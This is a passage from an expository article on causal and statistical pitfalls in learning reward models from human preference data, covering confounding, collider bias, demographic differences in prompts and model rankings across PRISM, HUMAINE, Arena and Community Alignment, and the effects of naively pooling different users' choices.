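The two datasets with the lowest connectivity produced the least accurate models, which fits the theory, but accuracy did not follow connectivity exactly. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and produced a slightly more accurate model, while SHP has the highest connectivity and came second in accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margins. Because the four datasets differ in many ways, comparing them cannot show how much of the variation is due to connectivity. The calculation also treats all users as one population, so a developer worried about groups of users would have to repeat it for each group.

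### Two causal questions about the same data

A developer training a reward model wants to know how prompts and responses affect choices. User type is a confounder for this question, because it influences both the prompt and the choice. Someone comparing groups wants to know how user type affects choices. User type is now the cause, and the prompt lies on a path from it to the choice:

user type → prompt → choice

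user type → choice

A variable on such a path is a mediator. The total effect of user type runs along both paths, and the direct effect only along the lower one. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018) gives the standard example of gender and hiring, where the usual question is whether gender directly affects the decision, apart from its effects on other things employers consider.

In the earlier case where B liked long responses less than A did but asked for advice more often, the total effect was +10 points and the direct effect was −20. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) describes the same contrast in studies of race as a difference in whether the analyst compares or averages first. An analyst can compare groups at each shared profile and then average the differences, or average each group over its own profiles and then compare the averages. With prompt types in place of profiles, the first method gives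 the direct effect of −20 and the second gives the total effect of +10.

The direct effect is the relevant figure when a chatbot has just received a question about tax, because the prompt is fixed and only the response can vary. A company that wants to forecast how often each group will pick long answers next month needs the total effect, because the groups will keep asking different things.

"The effect of user type" needs interpretation because an experiment can't turn a layperson into a doctor. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) face the same difficulty with race in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*. Following Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, they imagine replacing the civilian in an encounter with a comparable person of another race who behaves in a comparable way. For a chatbot, we can imagine replacing the user with someone of another type. The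 direct effect compares how the two people would judge responses to the same prompt. The total effect compares their judgments when each writes their own prompt.

In the policing study, police records cover only the people whom officers stopped, so comparing how often officers used force against them leaves out any effect of race on being stopped. Zhao and colleagues give an example where minorities make up 80 per cent of the stops but only 25 per cent of the encounters. The ratio of minorities' risk of police force to other people's is then 12 times as large across all encounters as among stops alone. When Zhao and colleagues reanalysed data from New York, they found that the simple comparison might understate the effect by a factor of 10 or more. The size of that estimate depends on outside surveys, which recorded no encounters that ended without a stop.

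### Why people who send the same prompt may not be comparable

Comparing people on the same prompt does not isolate the direct effect, because some of the reasons people choose their prompts also affect which responses they like. The comparison would work if the prompt were the only thing that differed between groups.

In the medical example, the 40 of 900 laypeople who asked the specialist question are unlikely to be typical. Some may have learned to read technical material while living with an illness for years or caring for a relative. Suppose for simplicity that all the experts have the same preferences, but that 90 of the 900 laypeople have a strong interest of this kind. These 90 pick the technical response 80 per cent of the time, and the other 810 pick it 20 per cent of the time. If 20 people from each of these subgroups ask the question, the technical response wins 50 per cent of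 the laypeople's comparisons, as in the earlier calculation. If all 900 had judged the same responses, it would have won only 26 per cent.

| | Experts | Laypeople | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who asked the question | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| All users, if everyone judged it | 70% | 26% | 44 points |

Holding the prompt fixed hides more than half of the difference between experts and laypeople. It also makes the earlier correction too small. Weighting by expertise reduced the technical response's overall win rate from 62 to 52 per cent, but the true figure is about 30, because the weighting used the laypeople who asked to represent 860 who did not. The measured difference can even change sign. If 36 of the 40 laypeople had the strong interest, the group would pick the technical response 74 per cent of the time and would seem to like technical answers more than experts do, even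 though experts' true preference for them would still be 44 points higher.

Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence. Here, the collider is whether someone asks a specialist question, which depends on both expertise and personal interest. Among people who ask, laypeople are more likely than experts to have a personal interest. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) explains that selecting people by a collider, or by anything the collider influences, creates this kind of association. Because interest also affects which response people choose, the association distorts the comparison between experts and laypeople.

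Medical researchers can make the same error. In an example from *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups*, an aggressive treatment has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack. Yet among patients who develop kidney failure, the risk is 30 per cent with the treatment and 24 per cent without it. The treatment changes who develops kidney failure, so the treated and untreated patients who develop it differ in other ways. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that controlling for a mediator normally leaves only the direct effect, but the estimate is biased if the mediator and the outcome share a hidden cause.

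The problem disappears if the developer knows each person's true user type, because everyone within a type has the same preferences by definition. In the example, laypeople with and without the strong interest are two types. A developer who recorded that interest could estimate the rates of 80 and 20 per cent separately, weight them by 90 and 810, and recover the correct 26 per cent. In practice, developers know attributes such as country, profession or subscription plan, which at best correspond loosely to user types. They can instead avoid the problem by asking a random sample of laypeople to judge the specialist question, which is one of several study designs that deliberately create overlap.

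### What several environments could add

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient for identification but not necessary. Weaker conditions may be enough, particularly if the data come from several environments, such as different products, countries or seasons. They leave the details to future work.

A change in circumstances can help separate preferences from what people ask if it affects what they ask but not what they like. Suppose A's members start asking for tax advice because a filing deadline is approaching. If they pick the longer response 80 per cent of the time, the shared-preference account was right. If they pick it 30 per cent of the time, the fixed-preference account was right. Economists use the same idea when they don't know which options people considered. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), one established approach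 relies on some variables that affect the available options but not preferences, and others that affect preferences but not the available options. The tax deadline would have to meet a similar condition, which it wouldn't if people under time pressure also wanted shorter answers.

Several environments can even help when nobody knows which type each user belongs to. Suppose type A accounts for 10 per cent of the advice prompts on one site and 50 per cent on another, and type B sends the rest. The developer knows these shares from a survey but can't label individual users. The longer response wins 75 per cent of advice comparisons on the first site and 55 per cent on the second. If a and b are the two types' rates on advice, then:

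0.1a + 0.9b = 75

0.5a + 0.5b = 55

The only solution is a = 30 and b = 80, so the types disagree about advice. If they had the same preferences, the longer response would have won equally often on both sites. This reasoning assumes that each type has the same preferences on both sites, and that the sites receive similar advice prompts and offer similar responses. A third site can partly check these assumptions. If A sends 30 per cent of the advice prompts there, the longer response should win 65 per cent of the time, and a very different result would show that at least one assumption is wrong.

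*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves a related result for reward models that learn features from text. Under certain conditions, a program can recover the features that determine the reward, up to a reversible recoding. One condition is that environments differ only in irrelevant features, while the relation between the relevant features and the reward stays the same. This may be reasonable when a developer changes the formatting of responses. It is harder to defend when the environments are different groups of users, because a new product or country usually brings in people with different preferences as well as different questions.

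Adding environments also does not guarantee overlap. If A sends no advice prompts on any site, its share is zero in every equation and a drops out, so adding more sites cannot reveal A's preferences about advice.

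## How much do groups differ in their prompts, and in their judgements of the same prompt?

Real groups of users ask for different things, though they often share enough topics to make a comparison possible. Researchers know much less about how the groups' preferences differ, because most studies let people choose their own prompts and then compare the groups across all prompts.

### Who asks about what

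PRISM, the dataset in which response length mattered more on controversial topics, also records in detail who asked what. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and birthplace. They asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to the person, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023.

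Kirk and colleagues used a program that groups prompts by meaning to sort 70 per cent of the opening prompts into 22 topics. For each topic, they estimated how much each personal characteristic changed the chance that someone would raise it, holding the other characteristics and the kind of conversation constant. About 11 per cent of the estimates were statistically significant at the 99 per cent level, whereas chance alone would produce about 1 per cent. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants did. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

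Despite these differences, people from different groups write many similar prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that 84 per cent of small clusters of very similar prompts had at least as varied a mix of people as random sampling would produce. But the study's instructions created some of this overlap. Everyone had to hold two conversations of each kind, and the kind of conversation affected how often people raised every topic except climate change. Someone who normally asks only about spreadsheets, for example, still had to raise two controversial subjects, so ordinary use probably has less overlap.

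WildChat comes closer to ordinary use, because its users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers keep their conversations. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures how similar the opening English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 were between groups. One of its measures, MAUVE, maps each prompt by meaning and compares how often two sets of prompts fall in each part of the map. A score near 1 means the two sets are alike, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

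| Prompts compared | Average similarity (MAUVE) |
|---|---|
| Random samples of all users | 0.96 |
| Users who joined at different times or sent different numbers of prompts | 0.61 |
| Different periods | 0.54 |
| Different places | 0.05 |

The last figure may exaggerate how much prompts differ between California, Paris and Tokyo, three of the nine places in the study. Taken literally, it means that people there ask for almost entirely different things. But the samples consist of prompts, not people, and Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send many versions of one template, so a few such users could supply much of one place's sample. Language may also contribute, since one of the typical prompts from Paris is in French even though the researchers meant to keep only English. The 0.61 is easier to believe, but it compares early users with late ones and heavy users with light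 ones, so it doesn't show how much prompts differ by age, gender or profession.

Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether such differences affect a trained model. They trained one model on a target group's prompts and another on a different group's, using the answers that OpenAI's models had given. GPT-4o then judged both models' responses to new prompts from the target group. The model trained on the wrong group lost about 87 per cent of the comparisons between user groups and 88 per cent of those between places. In the comparisons over time, the model with the older data lost 44 per cent and won 37 per cent, but those two models shared much of their training data. The experiment suggests that what a model learns from one group's prompts can transfer badly to another's, but it doesn't measure preferences, because no person judged the responses.

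The topic of a conversation can also change a model's later answers, and so the responses a user chooses from. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from PRISM and from Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Meta collected. They added questions about salaries, medical care, the law, politics or welfare benefits to the end of each conversation, then checked whether three models' answers depended more on who had written the conversation or on what it was about.

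Differences between demographic groups were small. Where they were statistically significant, the recommended salaries for the two most different groups were $342 apart on average and $883 apart at most. On the yes-or-no questions, the most different groups received different answers to at most two questions in 50. But individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000. Topic was generally the best predictor of the answers. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Google's Gemma model recommended to two PRISM users.

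| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

In PRISM, discussing different topics adds $173 to $194 to the difference between two people's salary recommendations, while belonging to different groups adds $4 to $25. But two people from the same group who discussed the same topic still received recommendations $1,483 apart, so PRISM's broad topics leave most of the variation unexplained. In Community Alignment, Neplenbroek and colleagues treated each preset opening prompt as its own topic. A statistical model with all their measures explained 78 per cent of the variation in the salaries that Meta's Llama recommended, and the topics were the strongest predictors.

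Groups can still receive different answers because they choose different topics. Younger PRISM users talk more about job searches, and the models recommended lower salaries after those conversations, which helps explain why younger users received slightly lower recommendations. This is a composition effect in the models' answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not measure which answers people prefer, so their results cannot show whether younger and older users would judge the same answer differently.

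### Do groups prefer different models?

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to compare which models different people prefer, and two later studies made the same comparison with other data. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses data from people recruited in Britain and the United States for a project called HUMAINE. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses Arena votes by language. In all three studies, people chose what to ask.

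| | Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | Petrova and colleagues (HUMAINE) | Moondra and colleagues (Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the ranking | 1,246 people, 6,669 conversations | 23,404 people | 89,193 votes with a winner, plus ties |
| Models | 21 | 28 | 52 |
| Groups | Region | Age, ethnicity and politics | Language of the prompt (116 languages) |
| Reported gap | Some models move 4 to 7 places | Average shift of 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity | The top five models move 5 to 14 places on average across language families |
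| Control for task or topic | Equal numbers of each kind of conversation, but no control for topic | None | Some rankings use one language and one of ten broad tasks |

Kirk and colleagues themselves raise the problem of composition effects, with the example that men might ask more about aliens and GPT-4 might know little about them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model wins 30 per cent of its comparisons on aliens and 60 per cent on everything else, whoever is judging. If aliens make up 20 per cent of men's prompts and 5 per cent of women's, the model wins 54 per cent of the time with men and 58.5 per cent with women, although men and women have the same preferences.

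To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using only participants who had held equal numbers of each kind of conversation. This balance mattered because an open model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in those where participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. But topics can still differ within each kind. For example, an American and a Nigerian may both hold two controversial conversations but discuss quite different controversies.

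Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts could all be composition effects. Some could also be noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people varied a lot.

The same caution applies to another of their experiments, in which a small group picks one model for everybody. When the group was 100 white Americans, the average rating among all Americans tended to be higher than when it was a representative 100, but people who weren't white were worse off. The chosen model may have suited white participants' tastes, or it may have been better at answering the questions they asked.

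The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of getting a person's highest rating when it appeared with three others. People's favourites therefore often differed, but they were rating answers from their own conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would disagree about the same answers.

#### HUMAINE and the age gap

HUMAINE participants talked to two unnamed models at once, and every message went to both. After at least three exchanges, they picked an overall winner and compared the models on four specific qualities, with ties allowed. Sending both models the same messages makes the comparison between them fair, but a 25-year-old's judgements still aren't comparable with a 60-year-old's, because each participant chose their own subject.

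To calculate the rankings, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and demographic groups. The advantage of model i over model j for a particular person is:

(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3

Here θ is a model's general appeal, and u is the sum of the model's adjustments for the person's age, ethnicity and politics. The formula can separate the effects of these three characteristics. If older people of every ethnicity and party favour a model, for instance, the model's adjustment for older people is higher. But the formula has no term for topic, so if older people asked more about health and one model gave better health advice, that would also raise the model's adjustment for older people.

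The largest differences were between age groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole age gap, because Petrova and colleagues divided each country into only three age groups, so each group was relatively large. Older and younger people seem to differ in what they ask, what they like, or both.

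Older people also declared more ties. The overall tie rate rose from 9.7 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5 per cent among those aged 55 and over. On task performance and reasoning, it rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should do. Another possibility is that older people ask more questions that both models answer equally well. The groups may also have seen different pairs of models, because the researchers ran a separate tournament for each group and kept choosing pairs whose result was hard to predict.

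Petrova and colleagues have some of the information needed to investigate this, because they had a language model label every conversation by subject and task. They did not use the labels in the rankings. About 72 per cent of the conversations were requests for information, and health was the most common of 41 subjects, at 13 per cent. An analyst could use these labels to compare age groups within each subject and then apply Kitagawa's formula to the difference.

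HUMAINE has too few verdicts to cover every combination of model pair and subject. Its 28 models form 378 possible pairs, which makes 15,498 combinations. Its 119,890 judgements are spread over five questions, so it has about 24,000 overall verdicts, or fewer than two per combination even before the analyst divides people by age. Grouping the subjects into a few broad categories and adding a term for each category to the formula would be more practical. If the age adjustments then shrank, part of the age gap would be a composition effect.

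#### Arena votes by language

Moondra and colleagues don't know who cast the votes they analysed, so they grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. Unlike age, language is part of the prompt itself, so people writing in Thai and people writing in English have no prompts in common unless researchers translate them.

The responses may differ in quality too. A Thai speaker and an English speaker could agree about what makes a good answer, but a model might be able to write one only in English. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 in votes on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Speakers of these languages may dislike its style, it may write their languages poorly, or they may ask about subjects on which it is weak.

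Moondra and colleagues argue that a single ranking hides strong disagreement between groups. Part of their evidence is that 72 per cent of the votes with a winner cancel out, meaning that each can be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. But people with identical preferences can produce this figure. If one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, the 36 votes for the loser cancel 36 of the votes for the winner, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of about 0.58, shared by everyone, produces that split. Votes on Arena also usually concern different prompts, and each model may be better at some of them.

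Their other main evidence is that rankings for individual languages predict the winners with much more confidence than the global ranking, which gave the actual winner at least a 70 per cent chance in only about 10 per cent of votes. But the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to calculate it, and they accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. A model that appears once in such a group and loses will get a very low score, and the ranking will then seem to have predicted its defeat.

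Moondra and colleagues describe an extreme case in Italian creative writing. Voters preferred a Llama 4 model to GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 to an Amazon model. Nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other, but the calculation still ranked all four. However, random groups of votes produced less certain rankings than groups that shared a language, which suggests that language matters. A stronger test would calculate rankings from some of the votes and use those rankings to predict the rest.

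The study examines tasks more closely than HUMAINE does. Rankings for a single task, such as coding or creative writing, were about as uncertain as the global ranking, which suggests that the broad type of task matters less than language. But the language groups are also smaller, which gives the calculation more room to fit chance results. The 116 languages average about 770 votes each, while ten task categories, with every prompt in at least one, would average at least 8,900.

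Moondra and colleagues also calculated rankings for combinations of language and task. For example, they report that the top models for coding in English and for creative writing in German both differ from the top model in the global ranking. Those two groups differ in both language and task. Comparing coding in English with coding in German would hold the broad task constant, though the coding questions might still differ. The reported differences between languages could therefore come from the prompts, the quality of the responses, small samples, or real differences in taste.

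In all three studies, small differences in win rates can cause large changes in rank. On Arena's website in May 2026, only 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth. Moondra and colleagues calculate that this gives the first a 53 per cent chance of beating the fiftieth. On the usual scale for such scores, where 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, the chance would be 57 per cent. Either way, a composition effect of a few percentage points, like the one in the alien example, could move a model many places. Win rates on matched prompts would be more informative than ranks.

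### What remains when people judge the same prompt

Even in PRISM, some people asked almost the same question. In one cluster of similar prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that individuals' preferences still differed within such clusters, so differences in topic cannot explain all the disagreement in PRISM. But 14 people are too few to measure a gap between the two groups. Each opening prompt also went to at most four of the 21 models, so two people who asked the same question may have judged different answers. The 14 also chose to ask about God, so they may not be typical of other religious and non-religious people.

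Community Alignment has many more judgements of shared prompts. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe it as 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, 19,981 of the 26,521 English conversations, or 75 per cent, began with one of 560 preset prompts. That is an average of about 36 conversations per prompt.

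Only the opening of a conversation can be preset in this way, because people then continue it themselves. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) analysed a balanced English subset in which conversations averaged about 2.6 exchanges. If that is typical, preset openings make up roughly 29 per cent of all the exchanges people judged in English. People who began with the same prompt could also have seen different responses.

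The strictest measure is how often several people judged the same prompt with the same set of responses. Zhang and colleagues report at least 10 judgements for each of 2,582 such sets. That is at least 25,820 judgements, or 11 per cent of the dataset if each counts as one comparison. These records are the most useful for studying group differences, because everyone judged the same responses to the same prompt.

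#### A survey with fixed prompts and responses

Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that was much closer to an experiment. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing, and prepared four responses to each. One was a Llama model's ordinary response, and the other three expressed opposite values or a balance between them. For instance, one response might appeal to religion and tradition, and another to reason and social change. Professional translators translated everything into the local languages, and the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the same five countries.

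Each person picked the best response to each of 20 prompts, drawn at random from a set of 60, so large groups would have seen nearly the same mix. This is the only study in this section whose design rules out composition effects as an explanation for a sizeable gap between large groups. Translation also creates the overlap between languages that Arena lacks, provided the translated responses are equally well written.

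The conclusion Zhang and colleagues emphasise is that people within a country differ widely in the values they want responses to express. They scored each choice from 0 to 1 on two dimensions of values, traditional to secular and security to self-expression, and averaged each person's scores. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share clearly leaned towards each of the four combinations of values.

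Some of this spread must be chance, because each average rests on few choices. The two dimensions together covered 70 per cent of the prompts, so each person saw about 14 of these prompts, or seven per dimension if they were evenly divided. If everyone had the same preferences and picked the traditional, balanced and secular responses equally often, a quarter of the participants would still score below 0.3 or above 0.7 after seven choices. Researchers could find out how much of the spread reflects lasting preferences by asking people more questions, or by checking whether their scores on half of the prompts matched their scores on the other half. Chance would affect averages for whole countries or age groups much less.

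#### When the responses are too similar

Giving everyone the same prompt can also hide disagreement if the responses are too alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both responses are secular, the two groups may choose in the same way, and the data will not show their disagreement.

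Sets of model responses to the same prompt often seem to leave out some values. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 models to respond to their prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the responses. When a model generated four responses independently, which is the usual method, an average of only 15 per cent of sets included a response with traditional values, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses together that reflected diverse values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. They used this second method to build Community Alignment.

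The measured gaps between groups in PRISM, HUMAINE and Arena could therefore be underestimates as well as overestimates. To measure the gaps accurately, a study needs both shared prompts and varied responses.

#### Gaps by education

Two groups can discuss similar topics and still not be comparable. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on Community Alignment and found that the models predicted choices less well for new users whose education had ended at secondary school or earlier. These users did not differ from others in the topics they discussed or in their English proficiency, so a different mix of topics is unlikely to explain the result.

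The preferences of less educated participants may be harder to predict, but nearly all of these participants came from a second wave of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues added to reach them. Anything else that changed between the waves could also have caused the gap. A comparison within a single wave would help, but only if that wave included enough people from each educational group.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) also found differences by education, in both PRISM and Community Alignment. The researchers trained a small model with DPO and measured how much more probability it gave to chosen responses than to rejected ones. This margin tended to be smaller for the education groups with the fewest comparisons, which the researchers take as a sign that training served those groups less well. But they did not adjust for the prompts, so the difference could be a composition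 effect if those groups more often asked questions on which the two responses were close.

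## What do reward models learn from such data?

Developers rarely know which user type made a comparison, so they usually train one reward model on everyone's choices, an approach known as naive pooling. In the coding-and-advice example, two groups with the same tastes seemed to disagree because they asked for different things. Pooling can cause the opposite mistake when groups really disagree and also ask about different things, because the reward model can learn a difference between people as a difference between prompts.

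### How much each group counts on each prompt

With enough data, a flexible reward model will predict how often the people who sent prompt x picked response y over y′. This pooled choice rate is an average over the user types:

pooled rate on x = Σᵤ P(u | x) × p(x, u)

Here p(x, u) is how often type u picks y on that prompt, and P(u | x) is the type's share of the comparisons on it. Bayes' rule gives that share:

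P(u | x) = n(u) P(x | u) / Σᵥ n(v) P(x | v)

Here n(u) is the type's share of all comparisons, and P(x | u) is its prompt distribution. The denominator sums over all types, so the shares add up to 1. A type therefore has more influence on the prompts it sends often, and more influence across all prompts if it votes often.

Suppose every comparison offers a technical answer and a plain one. Type A picks the technical answer 80 per cent of the time and type B picks it 30 per cent of the time, whatever the prompt. The two types supply equal numbers of comparisons, but A supplies 90 per cent of those on medical prompts and 10 per cent of the rest. The pooled rates for the technical answer are:

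- Medical prompts: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 72 + 3 = 75 per cent
- Other prompts: 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 8 + 27 = 35 per cent

Neither type's preference depends on the subject, yet the reward model learns to score technical answers higher on medical questions and plain answers higher on other questions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the technical answer's reward is 1.1 higher than the plain answer's on medical prompts and 0.6 lower elsewhere. A policy trained on these rewards will tend to give a B user with a medical question a technical answer, although B users prefer the plain one 70 per cent of the time. It will tend to give an A user who asks about a tenancy agreement a plain answer, although A users prefer the technical one 80 per cent of the time.

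More data won't help, because 75 and 35 per cent are the correct rates for the people who sent those prompts. The usual test of a reward model, predicting held-out comparisons from the same users, won't reveal much either. The table compares two models that predict the more common choice, one given only the prompt type and the other only the user type.

| What the model sees | Accuracy on users' own prompts | Accuracy if the developer assigned prompts at random |
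|---|---|---|
| Prompt type (naive pooling) | 70% | 50% |
| User type | 75% | 75% |

On users' own prompts, the pooled model is right 75 per cent of the time on medical questions and 65 per cent of the time on the rest. Overall, it is only 5 points less accurate than a model given each user's type. If prompts were assigned at random, half of each type's prompts would be medical. The pooled model would then be right about A users on 80 per cent of medical prompts and 20 per cent of others, and about B users on 30 per cent of medical prompts and 70 per cent of others. Its accuracy would average 50 per cent for each type, the same as chance.

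Training also favours the prompt-based explanation. Predicting the overall rate of 55 per cent for every prompt gives an average loss of 0.688. Using the prompt type reduces the loss to 0.605, and using the user type reduces it to 0.556. The prompt type therefore provides 63 per cent of the improvement available from the user type. The reward model receives the prompt as input but no record of the user.

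Frequent voters shift these rates further. If A users voted three times as often as B users but kept the same mix of subjects, the technical answer would win 78 per cent of medical comparisons and 42.5 per cent of the others.

Pooling also has an advantage. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that prompts partly sort users, so a model trained on pooled choices may learn to suit the people who typically send each kind of prompt. In the medical example, the policy gives nine out of ten people who ask medical questions the style they usually prefer, without any information about them individually. Because it lacks that information, it gives the tenth person the same style, which doesn't suit them.

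### Fixed weights and weights that depend on the prompt

Some analyses of disagreement give each group one weight for all prompts. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write the pooled preference in *MaxMin-RLHF* as Σᵤ η(u) × p(x, u). They describe η(u) as the probability that group u provides the feedback on a given pair, but use a single number for each group. In the medical example, η is 0.5 for both types, so the formula gives 55 per cent on both medical and other prompts. These figures would be correct if the developer had assigned prompts at random. When users write their own, the formula leaves out the 40-point difference between the prompt types.

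The fixed weights also affect which groups appear to lose from pooling. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the distance between the single reward model's parameters and the best parameters for group u is at least:

ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D)

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and D is an upper limit on the size of the features the model uses. The minimum distance is larger for smaller groups. In the paper's test on film reviews, most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but ignored conciseness.

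When weights depend on the prompt, a group can be a majority on one subject and a minority on another. In the medical example, 1 − η is 0.5 for both types, which suggests that pooling serves them equally badly. But 1 − P(u | x) for A is 0.1 on medical prompts and 0.9 on the others, and the reverse for B. The proof concerns one set of parameters for all prompts, so it doesn't apply exactly to these per-prompt figures, but the pooled rates show the same pattern. On medical prompts, the pooled rate is 5 points from A's rate and 45 points from B's.

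A small group may therefore be better protected on its own subjects than its overall size suggests. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the US Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it.

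Suppose 80 per cent of the customers are high-income, but low-income students are eight times as likely to ask how to pay for college. Low-income students then supply 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 comparisons on that question for every 0.8 from high-income students, or two-thirds of the total. Pooling might well favour mentioning the grant in answers to that question. The chatbot would still tend to leave the grant out of answers to general questions about applications, because low-income students supply only a fifth of those comparisons and may not know that the grant exists when they make them.

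*MiCRo* (2025) models the data as a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, one for each hidden group, with weights that depend on the prompt. This matches the formula for naive pooling, but we can't tell from the model's form where a pooled rate comes from. If technical answers are chosen 75 per cent of the time on medical prompts, A and B may disagree and A may ask medical questions more often, or everyone may pick technical answers 75 per cent of the time.

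### Why the choice of responses matters too

Pooling people who disagree causes a separate problem, even when every type sends the same prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues study "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. The more popular response ranks first if only two are possible, but with more than two, the order can depend on how often the developer samples each one for comparison.

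Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common user types and three responses to one prompt.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward and beats response 1 in 50.2 per cent of comparisons. But response 1 beats response 3 in 57 per cent of comparisons, while response 2 beats it in 52 per cent. If response 3 makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses, and the other two are equally common, response 2 ranks first. If response 3 makes up 4 per cent, its comparisons count for more and response 1 ranks first. The ranking changes even though nobody's preferences have changed, and it would still change with unlimited data.

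Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the ratio of the average benefit users could get from the best possible policy to the average benefit they get from the trained one. In the worst case for RLHF, this ratio grows exponentially with how reliably people choose the response they like more, and it has no upper limit if the developer's choices of the two responses in each pair are correlated. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds, more optimistically, that RLHF does nearly as well as possible on average if the responses in the training data have the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is fairly moderate unless the difference is extreme.

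These findings are compatible, because a bad worst case can be rare. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and leave out how a reward model generalises across prompts. Their ratio therefore doesn't measure the error in the medical example, which arises because different people supply the preferences for different prompts. Changing how the developer samples responses wouldn't correct that error, since the example has only two kinds of answer and the pooled model correctly identifies the more popular one on each prompt type.

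### Teaching a model two objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether knowing who made each choice solves the problem of pooling. They used HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's two crowdworker tasks. In this dataset, each objective is paired with only one type of prompt, so the original data don't show which response to an ordinary request is more harmless, or which response to a provocation is more helpful.

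Siththaranjan and colleagues had already filled this gap with synthetic labels that judge each comparison by the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these counterfactual labels to control ρ, the probability that the objective matches the type of prompt. At ρ = 1, every example is consistent, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5, half the examples are inconsistent, meaning they pair an objective with the other type of prompt, and the objective does not help predict the type of prompt.

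The researchers created six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with ρ ranging from 0.5 to 1 and equal numbers of examples for each objective. They told the models which objective applied to each comparison but not which type of prompt it contained. All the models started from the same numerical representation of the text, taken from Meta's Llama 3 8B, and had one of three designs:

- The Base model received the objective as an extra input alongside the text.
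- The Multihead model first converted the text into a shared representation, then used a separate output network for each objective.
- The Adversarial model had the same structure as the Multihead model, plus a network that predicted the objective from the shared representation.

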